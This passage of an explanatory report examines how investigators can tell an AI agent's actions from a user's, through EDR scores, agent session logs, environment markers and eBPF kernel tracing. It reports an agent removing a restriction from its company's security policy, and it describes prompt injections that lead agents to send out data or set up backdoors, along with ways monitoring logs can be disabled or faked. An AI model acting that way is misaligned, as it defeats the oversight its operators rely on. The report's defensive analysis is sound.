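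The two edits at 14:04 are much harder to tell apart. In both, Word changes a file within five minutes of Claude reading it, in the same session. Every signal is the same because the score measures how recently an agent was working nearby, which doesn't depend on who operated Word. Security Risk Advisors acknowledges this and considers "AI-mediated" the honest grade for a person's edit in these circumstances.

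The name of the class is misleading, since an event can be included even if no agent operated Word. The consultancy suggests that analysts read the class as "the user appears to have used Cowork to do X", which would be false for Dana's own edit. A more accurate note in the case file would be that Cowork had read the document four minutes before someone edited it in Word.

Dana's edit at 14:04 also scores higher than the agent's at 14:20. The agent's edit can score this low because an agent operating Word through the screen may not have to start a new process that the query could find. An edit at 14:10 would score 52 and still count as AI-mediated. By 14:35 the file signal would have expired, so an edit would score 15 + 5 = 20 and the model would hide it as background. Within the first five minutes, the score is the same whether the edit came after ten seconds or four minutes, though a ten-second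 gap might well suggest that the agent made the edit.

### What a score of 60 is worth

The score ranks events by how much evidence there is of an agent nearby, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance that the agent acted. As with a detector based on speed, that chance depends on how much of the work the agent does, but for this score it also depends on the person's habits.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that in one month the agent makes 40 edits in Word on Dana's laptop and Dana makes 1,000. Of the agent's edits, 36 have the three signals that add up to 60. So do 36 of Dana's, because she sometimes asks Cowork to summarise a document and then corrects it herself. The signals are therefore 25 times as common among the agent's edits (90 per cent against 3.6 per cent), which makes them useful evidence. But Dana makes 25 times as many edits, and the two effects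 cancel:

odds that the agent acted = (40 ÷ 1,000) × (0.90 ÷ 0.036) = 1

Odds of 1 mean that the agent made half of the edits scoring 60. Suppose Dana starts asking for a summary before she edits anything, so that 324 of her edits have the three signals. An edit with those signals still scores 60, but the agent made only 36 of the 360, or one in ten, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

### How points add up

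Another weakness of adding points is that several weak signals can together produce a strong verdict. Security Risk Advisors gave lower weights to the signals for AI-mediated actions to prevent this, but a person's edit can still reach the top class under the published points.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes file access as limited to connected folders, so a file that Cowork has read will often be in a folder the user opened to it. If the seed's command line lists that folder, Dana's edit at 14:04 gains another 15 points and scores 75. If Word also saves the report to an online drive, the same process has handled both the file and a connection, which adds 20 points. Her edit then scores 95, which is "Direct AI, local", assuming the query for file events uses all the published signals. Capping events carried out by ordinary programs such as Word at 79 points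 would keep them out of the direct classes.

Dana's unrelated work gains points too. If she renames a folder of holiday photos two minutes after Cowork was active, the rename gets 35 points from the shared session and the timing alone, which puts it in the class "Weak / review". If she uses an agent often during the day, much of her own work could be marked for review.

The points for suspicious PowerShell mix up attribution and harm. A PowerShell command that runs two levels below Claude in the process tree, within five minutes and in the same session, scores 15 + 20 + 15 = 50 and counts as AI-mediated. If the command is also encoded and its window hidden, it scores 95 and counts as direct AI. Encoding and hiding may be good reasons to investigate a command, but they are weak evidence that an agent ran it. Separate scores for who acted and how dangerous the action looks would serve an analyst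 better.

The deductions for noise reduce false positives. If OneDrive uploads the report at 14:04, the upload might collect the same 60 points as an edit, but the deduction of 60 for a known background program returns its score to zero. The consultancy describes the false positive rate without these deductions as "ugly".

Canale and Soulis's detector for unapproved agents reports a probable agent only if a process both contacts a language model and has a shell or similar program below it in the process tree. Extra points can't make up for a missing condition. This rule makes each finding easier to explain, but it would miss an agent that edits a document in Word without starting a shell.

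### Gaps in the data

The worked cases also assume that Defender recorded that Cowork read the report. Without that record, the score for the edit at 14:04 drops from 60 to 35, whoever made it. EDR products often don't record file reads because programs open files constantly. Trend Micro, another EDR vendor, lists file opening among the events that its sensor collects only in "hypersensitive" mode.

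Records of file changes can be missing as well. Mikkola and Kontio, in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, describe an incident in which an intruder had probably gathered stolen files in the Windows temporary folder, but Defender had no record of their creation. They found no documentation of what the product leaves out. Microsoft has since offered an optional setting that adds summaries of some events, but it uses more storage for customers who export the data. Organisations that want to use the score should first check that their Defender records the events used to calculate it.

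Security Risk Advisors notes that its method can mix up simultaneous agent sessions on one computer, because it matches events by machine and time. Matching them by the seed's unique process identifier instead should help. Product names and command-line text will also change, so the consultancy recommends comparing the list with fresh telemetry every quarter. The list is specific to Claude, so any other agent would need its own.

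Work inside a virtual machine is harder to attribute. The score gives 20 points to vmwp.exe, a Windows process that runs virtual machines, if it is working in a folder open to Claude, but this only suggests that something inside the machine touched the folder. In the desktop version that Anthropic describes, Claude's file tools run directly on the user's computer, where a sensor may record them, while shell commands and code run inside the virtual machine. The score would therefore have been better at attributing a file that Claude wrote with its file tools than one that a script in the virtual machine produced.

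Claude Cowork then changed more than a quarterly keyword review could handle. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and local sessions remain only for existing desktop installations. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates the change to July 2026, two months after the method appeared. When a cloud session needs a file on Dana's laptop, the request goes through the Claude desktop app, so Defender may still record the app opening the file, but it can't record the agent's work on the server. Anyone using the queries today would have to find out which seeds a cloud session still leaves on the laptop.

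Endpoint products are starting to collect better evidence. In June, Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that Defender would identify more than 20 types of local agent, which until then had looked like ordinary processes to most security teams. Microsoft says the inventory lists each agent's name, version and related process, along with the device and user. An analyst could use it to establish that Cowork was on Dana's laptop, but not whether Cowork or Dana made the edit at 14:04.

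A second preview feature comes closer to recording the edit itself. Microsoft says it inspects the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the replies for supported agents on Windows. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* (2026) describes a product that links the user's request, the AI assistant and the resulting file or process in one graph. A record from such a product of an instruction to type into Word at 14:04 would be far stronger evidence than a shared file. How much an investigator can rely on records from inside the agent is a separate question from how well ordinary telemetry can attribute an action.

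### How to test an attribution score

Security Risk Advisors mentions its own testing but publishes no error rates, with or without the noise deductions. It presents the method as a starting point, and the method may well be useful for finding events worth a closer look. But nobody outside the company can say what share of the events it labels AI-mediated were carried out by an agent, and an employer would need to know that before using the label against Dana.

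Canale and Soulis's evaluation is the nearest published model for a test. They ran 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads five times each, knowing in advance which was which. Their detector caught each agent in most of its five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. With only 12 agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it would detect ran from 74 to 100 per cent. They had also corrected the detector after seeing it fail on some of the same cases, and they warn that results on those cases no longer show how it would perform on new ones.

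Canale and Soulis tested an agent that opened a connection only occasionally. They detected it in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The difference came from timing rather than rights, because the agent and the scans both ran on regular schedules and each run checked at almost the same point in the agent's cycle. When Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments instead, they detected the agent 15 times.

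Their study tested whether an agent was present, but a test of attribution would have to determine who carried out each action. Researchers would have people and agents do the same office tasks in the same applications, sometimes taking turns in one session. They would record the screen, the physical keyboard and mouse, and the agent's clicks, all on synchronised clocks. They would use these recordings to label each event in Defender as the person's, the agent's or the application's own, since Word also saves files by itself.

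The test should include many edits like the two at 14:04. An agent could read a document, and a coin toss could then decide whether the person or the agent makes a predetermined change to it in Word four minutes later. A method that is right about half the time on these edits is no better than guessing. With its published point values, the SRA score would do no better than that, because both edits score 60.

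The people applying the score would see only the Defender data and would finalize the queries, points and class limits before starting. Some users, computers and agent versions should appear only in the final test. Otherwise the developers might tune the score to one person's habits or one version's command lines.

The results should show, for each class, how many events were the agent's and how many were a person's. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, because thousands of easy events from claude.exe could offset poor results in Word. The researchers should also compare the queries with a simple rule, such as attributing everything within five minutes of the agent's last activity to the agent. If the six queries did no better than that rule, there would be little reason to maintain them.

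Such a test would need a fair number of people. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the score wrongly attributes fewer than about 1 per cent of human actions to the agent, the researchers would need some 300 independent human actions with none misattributed. Edits from one sitting tend to resemble each other, so 300 edits by Dana in an afternoon would provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

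With enough labelled events, the researchers could also work out what share of the edits scoring 60 came from the agent. That share would apply only to offices that use agents in a similar way.

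## What do the agents' own records add?

Endpoint data could not distinguish Dana's 14:04 edit in Word from one that Claude Cowork made at the same time. But when an agent operates Word, its program sends the clicks and keystrokes. If the program also logs them, an investigator can check the log for an entry at 14:04.

Many agents log each session, partly so that users can return to an old conversation. These logs record both the agent's actions and the requests that led to them.

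### What a session record contains

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, list what Uber, the ride-hailing company, collects from its employees' coding agents:

- the user's prompts, meaning the requests typed to the agent;
- the agent's reasoning, the text in which the model works out what to do next;
- each call to an MCP tool, in order, with its inputs and its result;
- the MCP servers and software packages available to the agent.

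In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent then reads the user's keys for logging in to other machines and makes a web request. EDR might record the file access and the connection. Only the session record also contains the request for a summary, which required neither reading the keys nor making the web request.

Anthropic documents a similar record for Claude Code, which an organisation can send to its own log system. The main events are:

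| Event | Main contents |
|---|---|
| User prompt | The text of the request and its time |
| Tool decision | The tool the model wanted to use, whether it got permission, and where the permission came from |
| Tool result | The command, how long it took and whether it succeeded |
| Assistant response | The text that the model wrote to the user, without its "thinking" |

Each prompt has an identifier that appears in every event up to the next prompt, so an analyst can collect everything the agent did in response to one request. Niemi, writing for Elastic, says Cowork sends the same basic types of event as Claude Code.

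None of this reaches the employer unless someone turns it on. Even then, Claude Code removes the text of prompts, commands and responses unless an administrator changes further settings. Without those changes, Dana's employer would learn that the agent had run a shell command for three seconds, but not that the command was git push.

### Matching a tool call to a process

Suppose Dana's agent is Claude Code, her employer collects the full record, and an investigator wants to know who made a push that GitHub recorded at 11:51:30. The values below are invented.

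| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48:02 | Claude Code | Prompt: "Fix the failing test and push the result" |
| 11:51:28.7 | Claude Code | Decision: shell command allowed, by a one-time approval from the user |
| 11:51:29.0 | EDR | git.exe starts as CORP\dana, with the command line git push origin main |
| 11:51:30 | GitHub | Push from Dana's account |
| 11:51:31.9 | Claude Code | Result: git push origin main succeeded after 3.1 seconds |

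Claude Code writes the result when the command finishes, so the investigator subtracts the command's 3.1-second running time to find that it began at 11:51:28.8. The sensor recorded git.exe 0.2 seconds later, on the same laptop with the same command line. Unless Dana typed the same command at that moment, the agent made the push. The prompt shows that someone had asked for it.

Matching by time is harder when one tool call starts hundreds of processes, as a test run can, while Dana works in another window. The investigator can then look for the shell that started when the tool call began and attribute the processes below it in the process tree to the agent.

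The match would be more certain if the agent recorded the process identifier of the shell it started. The investigator could then look up that process, and check its start time in case Windows had reused the identifier. This wouldn't help in a VS Code terminal that Dana and the agent share, because both use the same shell. In that case, the text and time of each tool call are better evidence.

A trace identifier can avoid the comparison of times altogether. It comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs report what they are doing. A trace is the record of everything that followed from one request, and each step in it, called a span, carries the same identifier. Anthropic offers tracing for Claude Code as a beta feature. Dana's request would produce a trace containing these spans, among others:

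```
interaction               Dana's prompt and everything done in response
└─ tool                   the call that ran git push
   ├─ blocked on user     waiting for approval
   └─ execution           the command itself
```

While tracing is on, Claude Code puts the trace identifier into an environment variable called TRACEPARENT for each shell command it runs. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program passes to the programs it starts, so git.exe would normally inherit TRACEPARENT from the shell. A sensor that recorded this variable could link git.exe to Dana's prompt even if the clocks were out of sync. But the main fields of a process record don't include environment variables. Collecting all of them would be unwise because developers often keep passwords in them, but a sensor could collect only TRACEPARENT.

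Anthropic says Claude Code can also include the trace identifier in web requests to remote MCP servers. This would help with actions that leave no event on the laptop, such as a remote server using Dana's token from a data centre. If the server's log kept the identifier, an investigator could trace the action back to her prompt.

After a successful git commit, Claude Code can also record the commit's identifier. GitHub receives the same identifier with the push, so an investigator could tell which commits the agent made even though they all carry Dana's name. If Dana later edits a commit, the identifiers will no longer match, because Git gives the edited commit a new one.

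### Who asked, and who approved

In the example, the log shows a one-time approval, so someone answered "Yes" when the agent asked permission. Often the log lists the source of the permission only as "config". According to Anthropic, this covers company policy, the user's saved rules, the agent's current mode, and permission the user gave earlier in the session. The entry doesn't show which of these applied, so an investigator can't tell from it whether Dana ever considered the command.

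A prompt event isn't proof that a person typed something either. Claude Code also logs one for turns it starts on its own, and a script can start the agent with a prompt written weeks before. If a colleague used Dana's unlocked laptop, the log would record the request under her name.

The user fields in these logs can be as misleading as the account name in EDR. Anthropic warns that when a company builds a service for many customers on Anthropic's software, the identity fields describe the company's credential, not the customer who made the request. The developers have to add the customer's identity themselves. In team channels where several people can call on Claude, it works under an organisation-wide identity, so the user fields don't show who made the request.

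### Uber's detection system

Uber has used agents' session records in its Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR) system, which Li and colleagues described in May 2026. Once an hour, a small program on employees' MacBooks reads the files where three coding agents (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) store their sessions. It pieces the scattered entries together and sends the result to a central service. Each run takes about 0.18 seconds. In more than ten months of use, ADR reached over 7,200 computers and came to process more than 10,000 sessions a day.

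Uber could instead have used a gateway, a server that all traffic between agents, models and tools must pass through. Li and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to build, but say it would require changes to the agents, couldn't handle replies that arrive piece by piece, and would miss information stored on the computer.

Two language models look for harmful behaviour in the sessions. The first quickly clears the obviously harmless ones, and the second, which is slower, examines the rest. It can look up a tool's source code, Uber's security policies and descriptions of known attacks.

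The researchers built a benchmark of 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks to test ADR. It detected 28 of the attacks, or 67 per cent, and flagged none of the harmless tasks. The three other detectors they tested caught between 8 and 17 attacks and flagged between 30 and 40 harmless tasks. ADR did worst on attacks that abused the agent's permissions, detecting one of five. When the researchers skipped the quick check and sent everything to the slower model, ADR detected about 80 per cent of the attacks but raised two false alarms.

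Because there were so few attacks, the 67 per cent figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 79 per cent. The harmless tasks may also have been too easy, since GPT-4 wrote some of them by varying existing ones.

At Uber itself, only 34 per cent of the alerts that reached human analysts were real problems, mostly exposed passwords and tokens. Another 17 per cent were real but not malicious, such as tests by Uber's own security staff, and 49 per cent were false positives. This is consistent with the benchmark, because the 49 per cent is a share of alerts, not of harmless sessions, and real problems are rare. But many of the false positives came from long sessions with large codebases, which the benchmark may not have represented well.

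An agent carried out every task in the benchmark, so it tests whether a detector can recognise harmful behaviour by agents, not whether the detector can tell agents from people. In daily use, too, ADR reads only agents' logs, so a command that Dana types herself never enters the system. Li and colleagues did not measure how accurately session records could be matched to process events on a machine that a person and an agent share, which would be more useful for Dana's employer to know.

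### Shared formats

Uber's program has to be able to read the files of each agent it covers. Anthropic describes the format of Claude Code's saved sessions as internal and warns that any release may break software that relies on it. If all agents recorded their actions in the same way, a security team could write one query for all of them.

OpenTelemetry has been working on such a vocabulary. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation and the model, as well as a standard name, execute_tool, for running a tool. Programs leave out the text of messages unless someone opts in. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, according to Greptime (2026), a database company.

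In May 2026 these conventions still had the status "Development", meaning that names and fields could change. OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, and in August TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, reported that this repository was still in development. Agents can also send their records through OpenTelemetry without using its vocabulary. Claude Code, for instance, calls its tool results claude_code.tool_result.

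Security teams have their own shared format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which gives events from different products the same field names. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a set of fields called ai_operation, which cover the model, the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processed, and each participant's role in the exchange. In lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a copy of the schema from May, the next version was still in development, and the description of ai_operation also mentioned agent activities.

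OCSF already had an object called "Agent", but it refers to monitoring software. The examples in lmodel's copy include EDR sensors and backup programs. An analyst who searched this field for AI agents would find those tools instead.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, has proposed a way to record agents' tool calls in OCSF. Its example puts the agent in the user field and sets the user type to "AI Agent". That suits a customer-service agent with its own identity. For an agent working under Dana's account, the event would need to name both Dana and the agent.

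AWS says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together. Until that work produces a common standard, analysts will have to translate between formats to combine an agent's log with EDR data.

### Markers that agents pass on

Some agents also identify themselves to the programs they run by setting an environment variable. Claude Code sets CLAUDECODE, and Cursor sets CURSOR_AGENT. These markers are mainly for convenience. For example, a test program that finds one can print its errors in a form that suits a language model. A Cursor user asked for a marker in *Add AGENT=1 Environment Variable for Composer Runs* because a program had no automatic way to tell whether the assistant or a person was running it.

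Developers have not agreed on a standard variable for identifying agents. Some favour AGENT, while the web company Vercel promotes AI_AGENT. In a blog post about *is-ai-agent*, a library that detects such markers, sdairs found that only a few of the smaller open-source agents had adopted AGENT. The library therefore checks several dozen variables.

It also has to check the markers in the right order. Amp, another coding agent, sets Claude Code's marker, CLAUDECODE, for compatibility, and Qwen Code inherits the marker of Gemini CLI, the Google product it is based on. A simple search for CLAUDECODE would correctly identify some of Amp's commands as run by an agent, but would attribute them to Claude Code.

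About ten of the agents that *is-ai-agent* recognises also pass on an identifier for the session or task. If a sensor recorded it, an investigator could trace a process to the right conversation. Gemini CLI and two other agents don't pass this identifier to ordinary commands, and it is unclear whether Cursor's covers a whole session or just one command.

When a launcher starts a program and exits, the process tree breaks, but the program keeps its copy of the marker variable, so a sensor could still link it to the agent. Markers fail, as the tree does, when a program was already running, because a process normally receives its environment when it starts. Excel would have no marker if Dana had opened it before the agent used it. A build server that the agent started would keep the marker even while serving Dana's requests.

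Markers are also easy to fake. Dana could set CLAUDECODE herself before she runs git, and malware could do the same. An agent or a script can just as easily remove the variable. Markers are therefore useful for sorting ordinary activity, but they are weak evidence when someone has a reason to fake or remove them.

### Products that combine the records

Several vendors say they can do the matching for their customers. SentinelOne's Singularity Agentic Detection and Response, announced in October 2026, puts requests and processes in one graph. It is unrelated to Uber's system, which has the same abbreviation. According to Help Net Security, the company says the graph also shows which MCP server supplied the tool, and the product flags differences between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The announcement gives no test results, so it is impossible to say how often the graph links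 the right request to the right process.

Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) describes a timeline for each agent session that includes shell commands, file access, blocked actions, the models and add-ons in use, and the user's account. The announcement doesn't mention recording prompts or linking them to EDR's process events. Based on that description, Koi could help show that an agent had acted, but not what Dana had asked it to do.

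Koi also reports when an employee has signed in to a coding agent with a personal account, which the Windows account name cannot show. If Dana's laptop ran a session under someone else's AI account, an investigator would have good reason to ask who was using the laptop.

In Microsoft's case, records of agents' tool calls and of processes may be in the same search tool but in different tables. Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* tells analysts to look for tool calls in a table of cloud application events, whereas Defender keeps process events in a separate table. Analysts who follow the guidance have to write the queries themselves.

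### When the agent's log is missing or wrong

Security Risk Advisors raises the serious objection that an agent's log is not independent evidence. An agent that runs under Dana's account also writes its local log under that account, so Dana, the agent or malware could change the log. If logs were collected hourly, as at Uber, there would be up to an hour to do this before a copy left the laptop.

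Sending events out as they happen narrows that opportunity. Claude Code exports its logs every five seconds by default. But Anthropic says that events not yet sent are lost if someone kills the process, and that the agent continues without a visible error if the log server is unreachable. A code project's settings file can also switch off the export unless the employer has locked that setting, so a malicious project could stop the record before attacking the agent.

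The two records are most useful when an investigator compares them:

| Agent's log | EDR | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Matching process | The agent ran the command |
| Tool call | No process | The action needed no new process, it ran in a virtual machine or on a server, the sensor missed it, or the log entry is false |
| No tool call | Process below the agent | The agent program did routine work of its own, or the log is incomplete or altered |
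| No tool call | Process elsewhere in the tree | Dana or another program ran the command, provided that the agent's log is complete |

The last case matters most to Dana. If the log is complete and has no entry for the edit at 14:04, then Cowork didn't make the edit, and she or another program probably did. If the log could have gaps, the missing entry proves little. An employee who wanted to blame the AI would have to add a fake tool call to the log, matching the time and content of the real action. That is harder than changing a name in Git, but possible for someone who can edit the log.

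Many agents will have no usable log. ADR covered three products, and a home-made agent records only what its author chose. An attacker who installs an agent on a laptop has no reason to leave its logging on. Evidence collected from the operating system's kernel would depend less on what the agent logs.

Delay matters less for deciding who acted than for preventing harm. An hourly copy is soon enough for an investigation the next day, but by the time ADR detected exposed credentials, they had often already left the company. Uber responded with hooks, small programs that Cursor and Claude Code can run at set points in a session. Its hook searched each prompt for passwords and tokens and could block it before it reached the agent. Li and colleagues found that 206 of the 212 credentials it flagged were real. A hook can also observe what the agent is about to do, so it could give an investigator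 a record without waiting for the next hourly collection.

### The cost in privacy

A log of prompts reveals far more private information than a log of commands. People paste customer data into prompts, and they may ask an agent for help with a complaint about their manager or a letter to their doctor. Uber removes passwords and tokens from the records where it can, encrypts the records in transit, and lets only security staff access them. It keeps them for 13 months, more than twice as long as Defender keeps its telemetry.

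An employer can collect less, because Anthropic provides separate settings for logging the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. With only tool details turned on, the log could show that the agent had run git push, and whether someone had approved it at a permission prompt, without containing Dana's request. That may be a fair compromise for routine monitoring, but the employer could not tell from the log whether she had asked for the push. Her own saved session might be the only copy of the request.

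### Actions or intent?

CrowdStrike's Elia Zaitsev doubts that defenders should focus on records of language. "Observing actual kinetic actions is a structured, solvable problem," he told VentureBeat (2026). "Intent is not." By kinetic actions he means effects on the computer, such as changed files. He argues that people and machines can deceive in words, so no analysis of the words can conclusively establish intent.

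Li and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that, without the agent's prompt and reasoning, you cannot distinguish an agent stealing credentials from one saving a settings file. Like CrowdStrike, they are arguing for their own system.

"Impossible" is too strong, because a behavioural rule could flag an agent that reads login keys and then contacts an unknown server. That sequence deserves attention whatever the user asked for. But Elastic's case of the tunnel on a developer's Mac supports the broader point. Analysts had a detailed record of actions and still could not tell whether the tunnel was for a dashboard or part of a break-in. A saved prompt asking for a dashboard, in a session the developer recognised, would have made the harmless explanation much more likely.

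Zaitsev's objection applies more strongly to some parts of the session record than to others. Submitting a prompt is itself an action, since someone or something entered that text at that time, and a log can record it as reliably as it records a command. What the person meant may still be open to dispute, because a prompt like "Publish the demo" doesn't identify which folder Dana had in mind.

The model's stated reasoning is much weaker evidence. The model generates this text before it acts, and the text may not describe what caused the action. If the agent writes that it is pushing the code to a public site because the user wants to share it, when a planted instruction on a web page led it to do so, an investigator who trusted the explanation would blame Dana. The investigator would do better to check what the agent had read before its behaviour changed, which requires a log that includes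 tool call results. The investigator could also rerun the task with and without the web page, although a model may not behave the same way each time.

Claude Code's exported events leave out the model's thinking, so an employer that relies on them gets only what the model wrote to the user. A detector that uses a language model to read reasoning and web pages may be reading text an attacker wrote. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to influence ADR's own models this way.

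At the RSA Conference, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described an incident that shows how the two kinds of record could work together. According to VentureBeat, an agent belonging to the head of a large company lacked permission to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction from the company's security policy. Every identity check passed, and the company noticed the change only by accident. A record of actions could have shown which agent changed which file, but the company would have needed the prompt to find out whether the executive had asked for the change.

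## Can the operating system kernel label an agent's actions?

Because agents' own logs can be missing or altered, researchers have also looked for evidence in the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. If an agent changes a file, the kernel handles that request even if the agent's log doesn't mention it.

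EDR sensors already collect many of these events. Three recent research designs, AgentSight, Agent-Warden and AgentLoupe, try to link each event to the agent that caused it, or even to a particular prompt. All three were built for Linux and use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.

### How eBPF works

A monitoring tool with administrator rights loads an eBPF program and attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel's code that runs when, say, a process starts. A mistake inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier rejects any program unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use only memory it is allowed to use. An accepted program then runs each time the kernel reaches the hook.

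eBPF programs keep information between events in tables called maps. For example, one program could watch process starts and add each new process to a map if its parent is already there. Another could watch file writes and check whether the writing process is in the map. The results go to ordinary software outside the kernel for storage and analysis.

eBPF can also attach to functions in ordinary programs, which gives a tool access to an agent's conversation with its model. Agents normally encrypt that conversation with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The tool copies each prompt just before the encryption function runs and each response just after decryption, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

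### Matching model traffic to system calls

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that records the model traffic and the system calls separately and then joins them. It puts no label on processes or files. Instead, it uses three clues to link a model's response to a later event:

- the process responsible for the event descends from the agent;
- the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
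- a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in the event.

A second language model then reads the joined record and judges whether the agent's behaviour fits its task.

In one test, the researchers told an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page where a hidden prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score. Another test involved an agent that kept repeating a failed web search, and the remaining one involved six agents that delayed one another by locking files.

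The paper says the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships", but it reports no accuracy figure for the links. The time window is a weak point. If a model's response starts a ten-minute test run, most of the resulting processes will start long after the window closes. The process tree would still link them to the agent, but not to that response.

### Marking what the agent touches

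Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, do without timing and model traffic. Their tool gives every process and file a mark of 0 or 1, where 1 means that a monitored agent may have influenced it. The agent starts with a 1, and four rules spread the mark:

1. A new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it when it loads another program.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
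3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

The exit rule is there for short-lived helpers, whose connection to the agent might otherwise be lost. Cui and colleagues summarise the effect of each event as

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is the list of all marks at time t, and C(t) records which item influenced which in the latest event. The operation ⊗ passes marks from each item to the items it influenced, and ∨ means "or", so an event can add a mark but never remove one.

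The researchers tested this by having an agent start a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated program on the same machine then read the file. Agent-Warden traced the activity to the unrelated program, but Langfuse, which records what an agent's software reports about itself, did not. The researchers ran the task 30 times with each of two ways of storing the marks, on two kinds of processor, and all 120 runs produced the expected result.

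These runs show that the prototype applies its rules consistently, but not how often the rules would attribute an innocent action to an agent, because the expected result came from the same rules. Agent-Warden also misses data that passes between programs through pipes, local sockets or shared memory, and it loses the marks on files when the machine restarts. Since the mark is only a 0 or a 1, it can't show which of two agents was involved or what anyone had asked for.

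### One label for each prompt

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific label. Its tool reads the model traffic, as AgentSight does, and assigns a new number whenever a process sends an independent prompt. Every later event with that number can be traced to the same exchange with the model.

The number spreads much as Agent-Warden's mark does. A new process inherits it, a process that writes a file leaves it on the file, and a process that opens or runs the file picks it up. It also spreads through network connections, and there is no exit rule.

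The first of two test cases used a scheduled task, which breaks the process tree on Linux just as it does on Windows. At an attacker's request, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour with cron, the Linux scheduler. When the script ran, it opened a connection for the attacker. The process tree led only to cron, but the label on the script led back to the prompt. In the second case, one agent session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents check for a project's rules. A later session followed the instruction, and the label on the file linked the two sessions.

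Bao and colleagues call the association "definitive", but they also say that the rates of false and missed links "remain unquantified". The two cases show that the method can make links that the process tree misses, but they don't show how often those links are correct. The kernel holds the labels in memory, in eBPF maps, and the paper does not explain how the labels would survive a restart.

### A script that Dana runs herself

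Suppose Dana switches to a Linux laptop. In the morning she asks her agent for a script that collects sales figures, and the agent uses a shell to write report.sh. In the afternoon she runs the script from her own terminal and keeps working. The table shows what each design would attribute to the agent under its published rules.

| Event | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
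| The agent's shell writes report.sh | Agent, through the process tree | Marked | Labelled with the morning's prompt |
| Dana runs report.sh, which writes sales.csv | Nothing, because her terminal is outside the agent's tree | Marked, because the script's process read a marked file | Labelled, because the process ran a labelled file |
| Dana types git push in the same terminal, for a project the agent has never touched | Nothing | Marked, because the script's exit marked her shell | Not labelled |
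| Dana opens sales.csv in a spreadsheet program, then saves a budget of her own | Nothing | Marked | Labelled |

AgentSight doesn't attribute the script's actions to the agent. Dana started the script, but the agent decided what it would do, and an investigator would want to know that if the script deleted something. Agent-Warden wrongly attributes Dana's push to the agent, although the script had nothing to do with it. AgentLoupe attributes the push correctly but labels Dana's budget as the agent's work, even if she typed every figure in it.

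The mark can spread further through a shell's history file. Many shells save typed commands to this file when they close and read it when they next open. Under Agent-Warden's rules, Dana's marked shell would mark the file, and every terminal she opened afterwards would be marked from the start. AgentLoupe has a similar problem with cron. If cron picks up a label by opening a schedule that an agent has edited, the rule for new processes would pass the label to unrelated jobs such as the nightly backup.

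Even the two pushes that Dana and her agent made from the same project would be hard to tell apart. When the agent saves a new version of the code, its git process writes to files in the project's .git folder. Dana's git must read some of those files to push, so by their published rules, Agent-Warden would mark her push and AgentLoupe would label it, even if she pushed from a new terminal.

Security researchers call this problem dependency explosion, which *SherAgent* (2026) defines as a single event influencing an excessive number of files, processes and other items. In its tests, existing tools for investigating attacks still kept many irrelevant items. AgentLoupe has several safeguards. A new prompt gets a fresh label, linked to the old one, so unrelated requests don't merge. An older label can't replace a newer one, and a label can't cross into another agent session. Administrators can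 also exclude noisy files or make labels expire. But the first three safeguards keep agents' requests apart from each other, and Dana's spreadsheet program sends no prompts, so it doesn't get a fresh label.

Two related systems, which use labels to block forbidden actions, handle the spread differently. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the exit rule, and its tests confirmed that a restricted process did not pass its restriction to its parent when it exited. Leaving out the rule would have kept Dana's shell clean in the example. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting a fresh process to clear accumulated labels. For attribution, this remedy would have to keep the label that identifies the agent, or an agent could lose its label by starting a new process.

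A label of this kind is best read as a sign that an agent's actions may have affected an event, not as proof that the agent carried it out. The route by which the label spread is more informative than the label. If git inherited the label from a shell that the agent had started, the agent probably made the push. If git picked it up from a project file, Dana may well have typed the command. AgentLoupe records each step of the route, so an investigator could check it, but a list of all labelled events would mix the two cases.

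### What the tracking costs

An employer is unlikely to run a tool that makes developers' laptops noticeably slower. The published tests found modest costs:

| Design | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Claude Code examining a project | 3.4% |
| | Claude Code writing code | 4.9% |
| | Compiling a project | 0.4% |
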